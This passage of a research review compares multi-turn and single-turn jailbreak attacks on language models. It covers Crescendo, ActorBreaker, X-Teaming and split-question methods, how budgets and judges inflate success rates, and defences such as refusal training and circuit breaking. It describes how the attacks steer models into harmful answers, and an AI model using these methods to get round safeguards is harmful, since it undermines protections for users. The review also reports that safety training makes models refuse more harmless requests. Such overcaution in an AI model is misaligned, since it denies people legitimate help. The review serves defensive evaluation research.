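Removing a turn from a successful attack stopped the jailbreak 47.1% of the time and made no difference the other 52.9%. Removing a turn from a failed attack made it succeed only 5.9% of the time. These results fit the finding by Wei and colleagues that attackers can often drop the opening messages. Chance should affect the results less here because the target model always chose its most likely next word instead of sampling at random.

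The test behind the 52.9% removes one turn at a time, so it doesn't show that an attacker could remove half the conversation at once. Suppose the bookshop customer asks about the muddy glove in one message and the stopped clock in another, and either clue is enough to point to the butler. Removing either question alone changes nothing, so the test would count both as unnecessary, even though removing both would make the attack fail.

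The 47.1% has the opposite problem. Some last messages refer to something in the missing turn, so the target may fail to answer because the request is no longer clear. The turn would then count as critical even if it had no effect on whether the target would refuse. He and colleagues describe the method as an approximate measure, not a true estimate of cause. It still seems useful, since an attacker trained with credit for the important turns succeeded on 77.5% of requests on average, compared with 72.4% for one trained with equal credit for every turn.

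An earlier refusal can also affect the model's later answers. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover after a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. A model that has refused once may tend to keep refusing, or the requests it refuses early may be ones it would refuse anyway. In the jigsaw experiment, replacing a refusal helped the attacker on GPT-4o but hardly at all on the other models, so the effect of an earlier refusal seems to vary widely between models.

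### How a divided attack can fail without a refusal

All the explanations so far concern willingness to answer, but as the cipher and jigsaw tests showed, the model also has to follow the request. As a rough approximation,

success rate = F × A

where F is the share of attempts in which the model follows the request, and A is the share of those in which it gives a harmful answer.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* reports a drop of 30% to 40% on ordinary tasks, which gives an idea of how large the loss could be. If F fell by the same proportion, A would have to rise by between 43% and 67% to keep the success rate the same. The loss in a jailbreak may well be smaller, because a judge can count a partial answer as a success, while a program with a missing part may not run. In the cipher test by Gibbs and colleagues, for example, the share of requests that models understood fell by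 only about a tenth.

Hadeliya and colleagues' 2025 results on agents show that a low success rate on harmful tasks can be misleading. As the added text grew, Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful tasks but also completed fewer of them. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it had not become safer in any useful sense. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its score on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so the extra refusals can't account for all of its lower score on harmful tasks. The team suspects that some of those refusals had causes other than safety training.

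These tests added irrelevant text and did not divide the instructions, so they don't directly update the earlier finding. They do suggest that anyone testing divided jailbreaks could also send harmless requests of similar difficulty in the same number of pieces. If the model fails those too, the failed jailbreaks are poor evidence that it would refuse.

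## How much of the multi-turn advantage comes from extra attempts and lenient scoring?

Extra attempts and lenient scoring probably account for a good deal of the multi-turn advantage, although nobody has measured the share directly. A smaller attack budget or a stricter judge can each lower a published multi-turn success rate by tens of percentage points, which is as large as many of the reported gaps between multi-turn and single-message attacks. In the most closely matched comparison so far, which used similar numbers of messages for both, multi-turn attacks kept a clear lead on one of three models.

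### Five turns are also five tries

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports one of the larger gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success. In its program, one language model rewrites a harmful request and sends it to the target. If the target refuses, the attacking model reads the refusal and writes a follow-up in the same conversation. The program stops at the first success or when it reaches a turn limit. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 35% of the time when limited to one turn and 86% when limited to five.

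Each five-turn attack starts with a single-turn attack and continues only if that fails, so the extra turns can only add successes. If every turn were an independent try with a 35% chance, the chance of at least one success in five would be

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ = 0.884

or about 88%. Five unrelated messages, none of them better than the first, would do slightly better than the conversation did.

But real tries are not independent. Suppose the bookshop customer asks about 100 novels and the chatbot gives away 35 endings. If it always gives away those 35 and never the other 65, asking five times about each novel still yields only 35 endings. If every try has an independent 35% chance of success, asking five times yields about 88. The true figure for repeated single messages could lie anywhere between the two.

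Repeated runs in *MultiBreak* suggest that extra attempts raise the success rate, but by much less than they would if the attempts were independent. On Llama 3.1 8B, scripted conversations from SafeDialBench succeeded 40.5% of the time on one run and 63.4% of the time at least once in five runs, compared with an expected 93% if the runs were independent. On GPT-4.1-mini, with a different judge, the success rate for conversations by human testers rose from 40.2% to 50.0%, compared with an expected 92%.

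Those runs repeated the same text, while Reddy and colleagues' program writes something new after each failure, so its later tries should be more likely to succeed where earlier ones failed. If a 35% rate grew in the same proportion as the SafeDialBench rate on Llama, it would reach about 55% after five tries. As a rough guess, extra attempts explain at least 20 points of the 51-point multi-turn advantage, and possibly all of it.

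The follow-ups may have done more than repeat the first try. Of the 65 requests that failed on the first message, 51 (78%) succeeded within the next four turns. That works out to a success rate of about 32% per turn, nearly the same as on the first. Requests that fail once should be harder on average, so we would expect plain repetition to produce a lower rate. Either the earlier conversation or the attacker's use of the refusals seems to have kept the rate up. Using refusals doesn't require a conversation, since an attacker can also use them to revise separate single messages, as PAIR does.

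Lenient scoring also favors the multi-turn attack. The judge checks the reply at every turn, and the attack ends as soon as one passes, so the judge has up to five chances to pass a failed reply by mistake, compared with one in the single-turn attack. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that wrongly passes 5% of failed replies would wrongly pass 23% of conversations with five failed replies.

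Reddy and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge and acknowledge that they did no large-scale human review. Their printed scoring formula is also hard to interpret. It adds weighted scores for refusal, convincingness and specificity, and a low total counts as a success. The paper doesn't give the weights, but unless some are negative, a more specific answer would raise the total, just as a refusal would.

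### The same five attacks under stricter conditions

Zhang and colleagues measured how much budgets and judges matter by running five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. The attacks were Crescendo, Foot-in-the-Door, Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker. The last two plan a conversation in advance and can start again with a new plan if it fails. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the messages for all five attacks.

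The original budgets kept each attack's settings close to those in its own paper and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target per request. The limited budget allowed five turns and ten exchanges in total, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The team also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a reply as a success only if three judges all agreed. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded on GPT-5.

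| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Under the original conditions, Crescendo looks like the weakest attack and Chain of Attack the strongest. With both controls, X-Teaming leads, Crescendo comes second, and the gap between best and worst shrinks from 57 points to about 18. On the other three targets, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, Crescendo comes first.

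The smaller budget lowered the success rates of attacks that rely on starting over. X-Teaming's rate fell by 25 percentage points when it went from ten plans per request to one. ActorBreaker's fell by 20 points, from 35.2% to 15.1%, when it went from five plans to one. Here too, the plans tended to succeed on the same requests. Five independent plans that each worked 15.1% of the time would have succeeded on 56% of requests.

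Crescendo's success rate hardly changed when its limit fell from ten retries per turn to three. On GPT-4o it rose by 5 points. That rise is almost certainly due to chance, which suggests that a rate based on 159 requests can vary by several points between runs. X-Teaming's final lead over Crescendo on GPT-5 is about 11 requests, so a second run might not reproduce it.

The choice of judge mattered even more for some attacks. When all three judges had to agree, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0% on GPT-5 and from 86.8% to 17.6% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the model behind all three judges, with different instructions for each, so these drops come from how each judge defined success, not from differences in model capability.

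A judge designed for a particular attack may also overfit to it and inflate the results, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. In the limited setting, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate under Chain of Attack's judge was less than half its rate under its own judge, although the two judges mostly gave similar rates for the other attacks.

Requiring three judges to agree could also overcorrect for lenient scoring by missing real successes. If each judge recognised 90% of real successes and their errors were independent, all three would agree on only 73%. An attack also stops once its own judge scores an answer as a success, so a lenient judge may stop it at a weak answer that the others reject, when a few more turns might have produced a fuller one. The 12.0% may therefore understate what Foot-in-the-Door could achieve if a strict judge decided when to stop.

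The study is strong evidence that the number of attempts allowed and the choice of judge can change a multi-turn success rate by about 70 points on a single model. But it didn't test single-turn attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the multi-turn advantage would remain if both kinds of attack were held to the same controls. Single-turn attacks also use retries and lenient judges, so those controls might lower their success rates just as much.

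These attacks can still succeed when the budget is fixed. In a later experiment, the team combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's retry rules, allowing 20 exchanges and no restarts. According to one of the three judges, which scores replies from 1 to 5, the combination succeeded on 38.7% of requests with GPT-5, 24.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 99.4% with Ministral 3 8B.

### Extra turns on newer models

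Wei and colleagues found that the number of turns an attacker gets still matters on newer models. They ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker for five turns and then gave every failed attack five more turns in the same conversation. The last column shows what a second, independent set of five turns would have achieved.

| Attack and target model | After five turns | After up to ten turns | Expected if independent |
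|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker, GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| ActorBreaker, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.4% | 46.5% | 45.8% |
| X-Teaming, GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 25.7% |
| X-Teaming, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 71.4% |

For ActorBreaker, five more turns helped about as much as starting over would have. X-Teaming gained less from them. With either attack, a paper that allowed ten turns would report a noticeably higher success rate than one that allowed five, even against the same target.

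### Conversations selected because they worked

In *MultiBreak*, the lead of multi-turn attacks over single messages grows as the conversations lengthen from two turns to six. But the researchers produced the conversations and the single messages in very different ways, so the growing lead may not mean that longer conversations weaken a model's safeguards.

The researchers trained several models to write scripted conversations and tested the results on four open-weight models with more than one judge. They kept only conversations that succeeded in at least 75% of model-judge pairs. They rewrote and retested the borderline ones, then trained the attacker models on the successes and repeated the process. The paper describes no similar selection for the single messages, which a separate generator wrote, so the comparison may favor the conversations.

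A test in an appendix avoids much of this problem. Trained attackers turned 50 new harmful requests into conversations, and the appendix doesn't mention keeping only the successful ones. The team compared these conversations with the original requests, sent as plain single messages.

| Target model | Plain single message | Two to six turns | Seven to ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
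| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The shorter conversations gained between 3 and 13 points, and going beyond six turns made little consistent difference. For comparison, the selected conversations in the main collection succeeded 63% or 68% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the judge. The attackers had trained on the main collection's requests and had never seen the new ones, which may explain some of the gap between the two sets.

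Even the smaller gains may not come from the multi-turn format. The single-message rates are imprecise because they represent seven, four and four successes out of 50. The single messages were also undisguised, while a model trained to write jailbreaks wrote the conversations.

Agreement between the judges and human reviewers also varied widely in *MultiBreak*, from 13.4% for the GPT judge on replies from DeepSeek-7B to 92.6% for Llama Guard on replies from Llama 3.1 8B. The full collection's success rate on DeepSeek-7B was 83.3% when scored with Llama Guard and 26.6% when scored with the GPT judge.

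The lower figure comes from the GPT judge, which missed nearly all the successful jailbreaks in the reviewed sample of DeepSeek-7B replies. It never counted a reply as a successful jailbreak if people considered it harmless. Since it agreed with people on every harmless reply, those can make up at most 13.4% of the sample. People must therefore have counted at least 86.6% of the replies as successful jailbreaks. Llama Guard made the opposite mistake and counted 60% of the replies that people considered harmless as successful jailbreaks.

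A strict judge can be less accurate than a lenient one, and the same judge can be reliable on one model and nearly useless on another. The GPT judge agreed with human reviewers 91.3% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini. The reviewers checked only conversations, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the judges are equally lenient with single messages.

### Both formats with a similar number of messages

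The comparison by He and colleagues is closer to a fair one. They gave each multi-turn attack one attempt of up to five turns per request, and adjusted the single-turn attacks to send the target roughly as many messages. The same classifier judged all the results. The table averages the success rates over three collections of harmful requests.

| Attack | Format | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
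|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single-turn | 29.8% | 26.4% | 4.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Single-turn | 43.2% | 30.9% | 3.3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71.2% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 55.8% | 21.7% | 8.5% |
| X-Teaming | Multi-turn | 44.5% | 35.6% | 35.1% |
| ActorBreaker | Multi-turn | 37.3% | 37.0% | 35.4% |
| Small attacker model, before training | Multi-turn | 43.0% | 23.2% | 20.8% |
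| Small attacker model, after training | Multi-turn | 90.9% | 82.6% | 81.3% |

On Qwen and Llama, the best single-turn attack beat every multi-turn attack except those trained specifically for the purpose. AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects strategies and reuses the ones that work, led Crescendo by 15 points on Qwen and ActorBreaker by 10 on Llama. On these two models, multi-turn attacks have no general advantage when the budgets are similar.

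The results on gpt-oss-20b are very different. Every single-turn attack averaged below 5%, while X-Teaming and ActorBreaker both reached about 35%. Some of this gap could be due to better writing, because GPT-4o planned or wrote the messages for those two attacks, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B wrote them for PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo.

The small attacker model helps rule this out. Before training, it was an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters, less than half the size of the model behind PAIR. Both attackers could send up to five messages and react to the target's replies, but the small model stayed in one conversation while PAIR started a new one for each message. Against gpt-oss-20b, the small model succeeded 20.8% of the time and PAIR 4.2%. The small model also did better against the Qwen target, by 13 points, but slightly worse against Llama.

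This is the best evidence here that conversations can help an attacker for reasons other than extra attempts, feedback or a more capable helper. However, the two attackers worked from different instructions, so their messages would have differed even without the change in format. The evidence also covers only three fairly small models.

The highest success rates in the table come mostly from training. The small attacker's average success rate across all three targets rose from 29.0% to 85.0% after training, with the same five-turn limit. He and colleagues trained their own attacker separately against each target, but used the published version of Jailbreak-R1, a trained single-turn attacker, unchanged.

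That training also amounts to extra attempts, which a per-request limit doesn't count. Over 130 steps, with four requests per step and eight conversations per request, the attacker held 4,160 practice conversations with the target before the test began. A single-turn attacker with as much practice might also have improved a lot.

### Do the two formats rank models differently?

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that models rank differently under multi-turn attacks than under single-turn prompts. If extra attempts and lenient scoring simply raised every multi-turn score, the order would stay much the same. Conley and Chang tested 15 commercial models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts and an average of 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt by, for example, playing a role, escalating gradually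 or rewording a refused request. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

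Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had almost identical single-turn success rates, but the lowest and highest multi-turn rates of all 15 models. The single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 points for eight models, and for three of those the single-turn rate was higher. A company that compared models only on single-turn scores could choose one that is much easier to jailbreak in conversation.

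All the models faced the same two kinds of test, so lenient scoring or extra attempts can't easily explain why the models rank differently on the two. Differences in content could explain it. The report does not state that both formats used the same harmful requests, and Cisco's team chose the single-turn prompts partly because they tended to succeed. A model that usually allows profanity but refuses violent requests might do badly on one set and well on the other, regardless of format.

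The two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast make a cleaner comparison because the model and the tests were the same except for reasoning. Turning reasoning on cut the single-turn success rate by about 30% and the multi-turn rate by about half. The multi-turn test therefore seems to measure something that reasoning helps with more, which could be the format or the kind of request.

The Nova results depend on what counts as an attempt. Conley and Chang report 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 per conversation, and calculate success rates as the percentage of attacks that succeeded. They describe an attack as an interactive attempt, but it is unclear how one conversation could contain nearly five of them.

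The rates would be higher if they measured how many conversations produce at least one harmful answer. If the attacks within a conversation were independent, Nova 2 Lite's 7.9% per attack would mean at least one success in about 33% of conversations, close to its single-turn rate of 34.1%. Nova Lite's 28.9% would become about 80%, well above its single-turn rate of 63.6%. These are probably overestimates, because the attacks are unlikely to be independent, but the Nova models' apparent safety in conversation could shrink or even reverse if success were counted this way.

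Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing evaluation data and did not recheck them. They also tested the models through developer interfaces, without the filters and custom instructions that many products add. Cisco has a commercial interest in the advice to test conversations separately, though the report also includes the results that make conversations look safer. The tested models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and their developers have since released several newer models. Anthropic's separate scores for one of these, Claude Mythos 5.1, also differed between single messages and conversations.

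### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The 51-point gap that Reddy and colleagues found combines the effects of three changes. The attacker gets more tries, can read the target's replies, and faces a target that sees the earlier turns. Four tests with the same number of messages could separate these effects.

| | Target sees only the newest message | Target sees the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
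| Attacker writes every message beforehand | Several separate single messages | Scripted conversation |
| Attacker reads each reply before writing again | Rewritten single messages, as in PAIR | Adaptive conversation |

Comparing the columns shows how much the conversation contributes, and comparing the rows shows how much the attacker gains from reading the replies. The comparison between PAIR and the small untrained attacker belongs in the bottom row. None of the studies discussed here reports results for all four cells with the same harmful requests and the same attacker model.

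The attacker should also have the same amount of practice in each format. If the researchers discard weak conversations before the test, they should discard weak single messages by the same rule. Five turns and five separate messages are equal in number, but the conversation takes more compute because the target receives the earlier turns again each time. Either the number of messages or the compute is a defensible measure of the attacker's budget, as long as the paper states which one it uses.

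If the judge checks all five replies in a conversation, it should also check all five replies to the separate messages, so that it has the same number of chances to wrongly count a success in each format. People should then review a sample from each format. Both formats should also use the same stopping rule, because an attack that ends at the first weak success leaves fewer replies for a later, stricter judge to score.

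The test also has to be large enough. Zhang and colleagues used 159 requests per format. With success rates of around 40%, a study of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference, it would need about 370 requests per format. Sending the same requests in both formats would somewhat reduce the number needed.

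## Do refusal training and safety prompts made for single messages hold in conversations?

Refusal training on single messages gives a model some protection in conversations, but how much depends on the attack. On one model, it halved Crescendo's success rate but lowered ActorBreaker's by only a sixth. Adding conversations to the training data helps most against attacks like those in the data, and often makes the model refuse more harmless requests. There is less evidence about safety prompts, and none of it compares the same attack in a single message and spread across a conversation.

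### People against four defended models

In 2024, Li and colleagues had experienced testers try to break four defences in conversation. All four were applied to Llama 3 8B, and none targeted a particular attack. The 537 conversations that Ha and colleagues packed into single messages came from this test.

Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, use circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT trains a model to behave safely while researchers disturb its activations. DERTA trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful reply.

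Up to three testers worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes each. The team also ran six automated single-turn attacks. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| CYGNET | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

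The paper's summary contrasts success rates above 70% for human attackers with single-digit rates for automated attacks. That describes LAT and CYGNET well, but human attackers stayed well below 70% on RR, and automated attacks already did well against DERTA. The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, so they may reflect different settings.

The gap is large on every defence, but the human and automated attacks differed in more than format. Most of the testers had already tested at least three leading models before release. They could read each reply, change tactics and hand a difficult request to a colleague, while the automated attacks ran with default settings. Two of the automated attacks had a different advantage, because they could use the model's internals and the testers could not. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

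Lenient scoring probably doesn't explain the gap. A human's attack counted as successful only if the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o all judged it successful. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the attacks that the reviewers had accepted.

The testers' comments suggest that some of their methods didn't depend on conversation. RR tended to produce gibberish when certain words came up, so testers gave those words new names. An attacker can also do that within one message, as in the cipher test. With RR and LAT, continuing a conversation could make the attack harder, because one bad reply often ruined the replies after it and the tester had to start again. DERTA was easier to persuade after a refusal.

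A better test of whether the format matters would give the same testers the same amount of time but allow only one message per attempt. Li and colleagues suggest restricting people to a single turn in future work. Results from the conversations packed into one message can't replace this test, because Ha and colleagues sent them to ordinary models without these defences.

Stronger models with only their developers' safety training are also vulnerable in conversation. *AMT-X* reports success in 66.7% to 78.6% of 42 cases on six recent models, even when counting only answers with complete, usable detail. It tested only seven harmful requests. It also didn't test a single-turn version of the attack, so although the models' training was insufficient, the results don't show that the conversation was the reason.

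### A safety instruction against a different attack

Developers can also give the model a standing instruction before any user message. Yang and colleagues tested two such instructions on GPT-4. The first, written by other researchers to counter persuasion attacks, described the model as not easily persuaded and able to tell right from wrong. The second described it as still able to tell right from wrong when a question arrived in parts.

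They used 50 harmful requests, made 15 attempts at each, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked.

| Attack | No instruction | Instruction against persuasion | Instruction about divided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, single-turn | 88% | 38% | Not tested |
| PAIR, single-turn | 54% | 14% | Not tested |
| Jigsaw, multi-turn | 92% | 84% | 76% |

The first instruction worked far better against the two single-turn attacks than against the jigsaw attack, which it stopped on only four more requests out of 50. That difference could easily be chance. Naming the division stopped the jigsaw attack on eight.

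On GPT-4, the jigsaw attack had worked almost as well in one message, mainly because of its opening instructions. The safety instruction may therefore have failed because of those opening instructions, rather than because the defence doesn't carry over to conversations. Sending the one-message version with the same safety instruction would have tested this.

Counting the best of 15 attempts also hides smaller improvements. If an instruction cut the success rate on one request from 90% to 20% per attempt, and attempts were independent, the attacker would still have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries. The instructions may therefore have reduced the jigsaw attack's reliability more than these figures show. For the same reason, the fall to 38% for persuasion is more impressive.

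Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, tested two other defences that work on the prompt. One rewords the user's message before the model receives it, and the other, called RPO, adds defensive text found by automated search. Each lowered the success rate of the team's own multi-turn attack, ActorBreaker, from 78% to 54% on Llama 3 8B. On GPT-4o, rewording lowered it only from 84.5% to 80%, while RPO lowered it to 50%. The test did not include a single-turn attack for comparison, so it can't show whether the defences work less well in conversations.

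### How much single-message training carries over

Ren and colleagues also found that circuit breaking with single-turn data lowered ActorBreaker's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 78% to 28%. The same kind of training with conversations lowered it to 16.5%, so single-turn data was enough to provide most of the protection.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, got a different result on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on single-turn data and another on the same data plus conversations, then tested both against three multi-turn attacks. The third, RedQueen, hides a harmful request behind a claim that the user wants to prevent harm. The last column shows the average refusal rate on four collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages.

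| Training data | ActorBreaker | Crescendo | RedQueen | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 76.0 | 62.0 | 39.5 | 8 |
| Single-turn | 63.0 | 30.0 | 11.5 | 12 |
| Single-turn and conversations | 15.5 | 12.0 | 5.5 | 31 |

Single-turn training alone achieved about four fifths of the total reduction for RedQueen and two thirds for Crescendo, but only about a fifth for ActorBreaker. So how well this training works in conversations can depend on the attack, even on one model.

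The added conversations may have made the most difference for ActorBreaker because ActorBreaker generated them. The second version also had more training data, which may explain some of its improvement. A cleaner test would train both versions on the same requests and the same amount of data, changing only whether each request came in one message or several.

With the added conversations, the model refused 31% of harmless requests, up from 12%. A model that refuses more of everything will also stop more attacks, so part of the improvement may not come from better recognition of harmful conversations.

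### How training on conversations works

Both experiments use conversations from ActorBreaker, originally called ActorAttack, which approaches a forbidden subject through people or things connected with it. In the bookshop example, the customer might first ask about the fictional inspector who solved the murder, then how the inspector worked, and finally what the inspector concluded.

Ren and colleagues ran the attack on 600 harmful requests. A judge found the first harmful reply in each resulting conversation, and the team replaced it with a refusal. This produced 1,680 training conversations. In the bookshop version, the chatbot would still talk about the inspector's methods and refuse only when its answer was about to reveal the murderer.

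The simplest way to use these conversations is to train the model to produce the refusal. In the notation used earlier, the training reduces

−log P(refusal | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model is likely to refuse message qₜ after the history Hₜ₋₁. Ordinary single-turn refusal training has the same form with an empty history. Another method, DPO, uses a harmful answer as well as a refusal, and trains the model to prefer the refusal.

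X-Boundary, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, works on activations and tries to avoid the extra refusals. It combines three quantities, each of which training tries to make small:

total = cᵣ × retain + cₑ × erase + cₛ × separate

The erase term measures how closely the model's activations on harmful exchanges still match the original ones:

erase = average of max(0, cos(new activations, original activations))

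The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering this term changes how the model processes harmful exchanges. The retain term keeps activations on harmless exchanges and existing refusals close to what they were.

The "separate" term pushes the activations for refusals away from those for harmless questions that look suspicious, such as a bookshop customer asking how many suspects the novel has. The weights c change during training, so erasing and separating count most at the start and retaining counts more towards the end.

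In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a much larger collection with their own attack. They generated 30,000 conversations from 10,000 harmful requests, varying the characters, settings and approaches. Where the attack succeeded, they too replaced the harmful replies with refusals. They used about 14,000 of these conversations in their training tests.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

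Training a model to refuse in conversations can also protect it against attacks left out of the training. Lu and colleagues found that training Llama 3 8B to refuse, using only ActorBreaker conversations, lowered Crescendo's success rate from 34% to 8% and RedQueen's from 25% to 0.5%.

Training on ActorBreaker conversations did not reduce X-Teaming's success rate. After Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the same conversations, ActorBreaker succeeded on 21.4% of requests, compared with 79.0% on the ordinary model. X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8%, compared with 85.5% on the ordinary model.

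The same team then compared training on the two collections. The table gives attack success rates (%) for versions trained on general data alone or on general data plus one of the collections. The last two columns cover single messages, some written as jailbreaks and some plainly harmful.

| Model and added conversations | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker | Disguised single messages | Plain single messages |
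|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 80.5 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ActorBreaker | 49.1 | 8.9 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, X-Teaming | 22.6 | 18.9 | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 79.2 | 21.4 | 27.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ActorBreaker | 77.4 | 8.8 | 26.1 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, X-Teaming | 40.9 | 18.2 | 28.8 | 13.1 |

Each collection protected best against the attack that produced it. Both also gave substantial protection against the other attack on Llama, but almost none on Qwen, where ActorBreaker conversations lowered X-Teaming's success by less than two points and X-Teaming conversations lowered ActorBreaker's by about three.

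The X-Teaming collection did better on average, but it was also about eight times larger in these tests. Rahman and colleagues emphasise the greater variety of its conversations, but the difference in size makes it hard to tell how much of the advantage came from variety.

The two X-Teaming figures for the trained Llama models, 49.1% and 22.6%, come from the paper's text. Its results table gives 93.7% and 52.2%, measured with a larger attack budget of 50 plans per request. The text figures presumably come from the smaller standard budget. If so, the larger budget more than doubled the attack's success rate, from 22.6% to 52.2%, against a model trained on that attack. The table has no large-budget result for the model trained without the added conversations, so it doesn't show how much the training helped at that budget.

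### Does conversation training help with single messages?

In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, training on conversations gave almost no protection against harmful single messages. The success rate of disguised single messages changed by about two percentage points or less in either direction, even where training cut the success rate in conversations by more than half. Plain harmful requests succeeded slightly more often after training in every case.

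Lu and colleagues found that DPO training on conversations made one of two models much better at resisting harmful requests sent in one message. Both were reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller models on its R1 model's output. On the Llama version, the training lowered the success rate of these requests from 55.4% to 17.5%, and refusals of harmless requests hardly rose. Surprisingly, the training helped less against ActorBreaker, the attack its data was based on, lowering that attack's success rate from 83.5% to 67.0%.

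On the Qwen version, the same training lowered the success rate of single-message jailbreaks only from 60.4% to 52.9%, so the benefit varies a lot even between similar models.

The two studies may disagree partly because their models differed before the extra training. Both DeepSeek models initially answered most of the single-message requests, so they had a lot of room to improve. The models that Rahman and colleagues trained already refused about nine in ten plain requests. Conversation training might restore basic refusal where it is weak without teaching a model to recognise disguised single messages. That would fit both sets of results, but neither team tested it directly.

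X-Boundary lowered the success rate of single-message jailbreaks to 13.3% on the Llama version and 20.8% on the Qwen version. These results are less informative about whether training on conversations also protects against single-message jailbreaks, because X-Boundary's training data also included single-turn examples.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

Conversation training often makes models overcautious. Llama 3 8B's average refusal rate across the four collections of harmless requests rose from 9% to 37% when Lu and colleagues trained the model to produce refusals, to 27% with DPO, and to 35% with circuit breaking.

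X-Boundary avoided most of this increase. Across three models with seven or eight billion parameters, it raised the average refusal rate by 4 to 8 percentage points, compared with 23 to 34 for circuit breaking, and gave similar protection against the three multi-turn attacks. The comparison slightly favours X-Boundary because its examples of suspicious but harmless questions came from the same source as one of the four test collections, but it also did better than circuit breaking on the other three. On one of those three, its refusal rate on Llama 3 8B still rose from 14% to 29%.

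All four collections consist of single messages, so they don't measure how often the trained models would refuse during a harmless conversation. That rate may matter more for a model that has learned to refuse late in a dialogue. Such a model could, for example, refuse partway through a long discussion of a detective novel.

Rahman and colleagues do not clearly measure this side effect. They include XSTest, one of the same collections, but convert the score and list it among the single-turn attack results. They do report a loss of ability in Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 70% of a set of school maths problems after training on general data, 63% with X-Teaming conversations added and only 33% with ActorBreaker conversations added. Llama's maths scores barely changed. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge a trade-off between safety and helpfulness in their trained models.

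### From one style of conversation to another

Even among multi-turn attacks, protection may depend on the kind of conversation the attacker uses. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025) built attacks around five conversation patterns: technical teaching, personal stories, hypothetical scenarios, requests for information, and problem solving. For example, the bookshop customer could claim to be a student of crime fiction, or a reader upset by the ending, when asking about the murderer.

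The team defended three small models against two of the patterns, personal stories and requests for information. They tried three defenses: fine-tuning, unlearning harmful content, and a separate detection system. All three lowered the jailbreaks' success rate more on the patterns they targeted than on the undefended ones. The difference was largest with fine-tuning, at 15 to 32 percentage points, and was greater on Mistral 7B than on Llama 3 8B.

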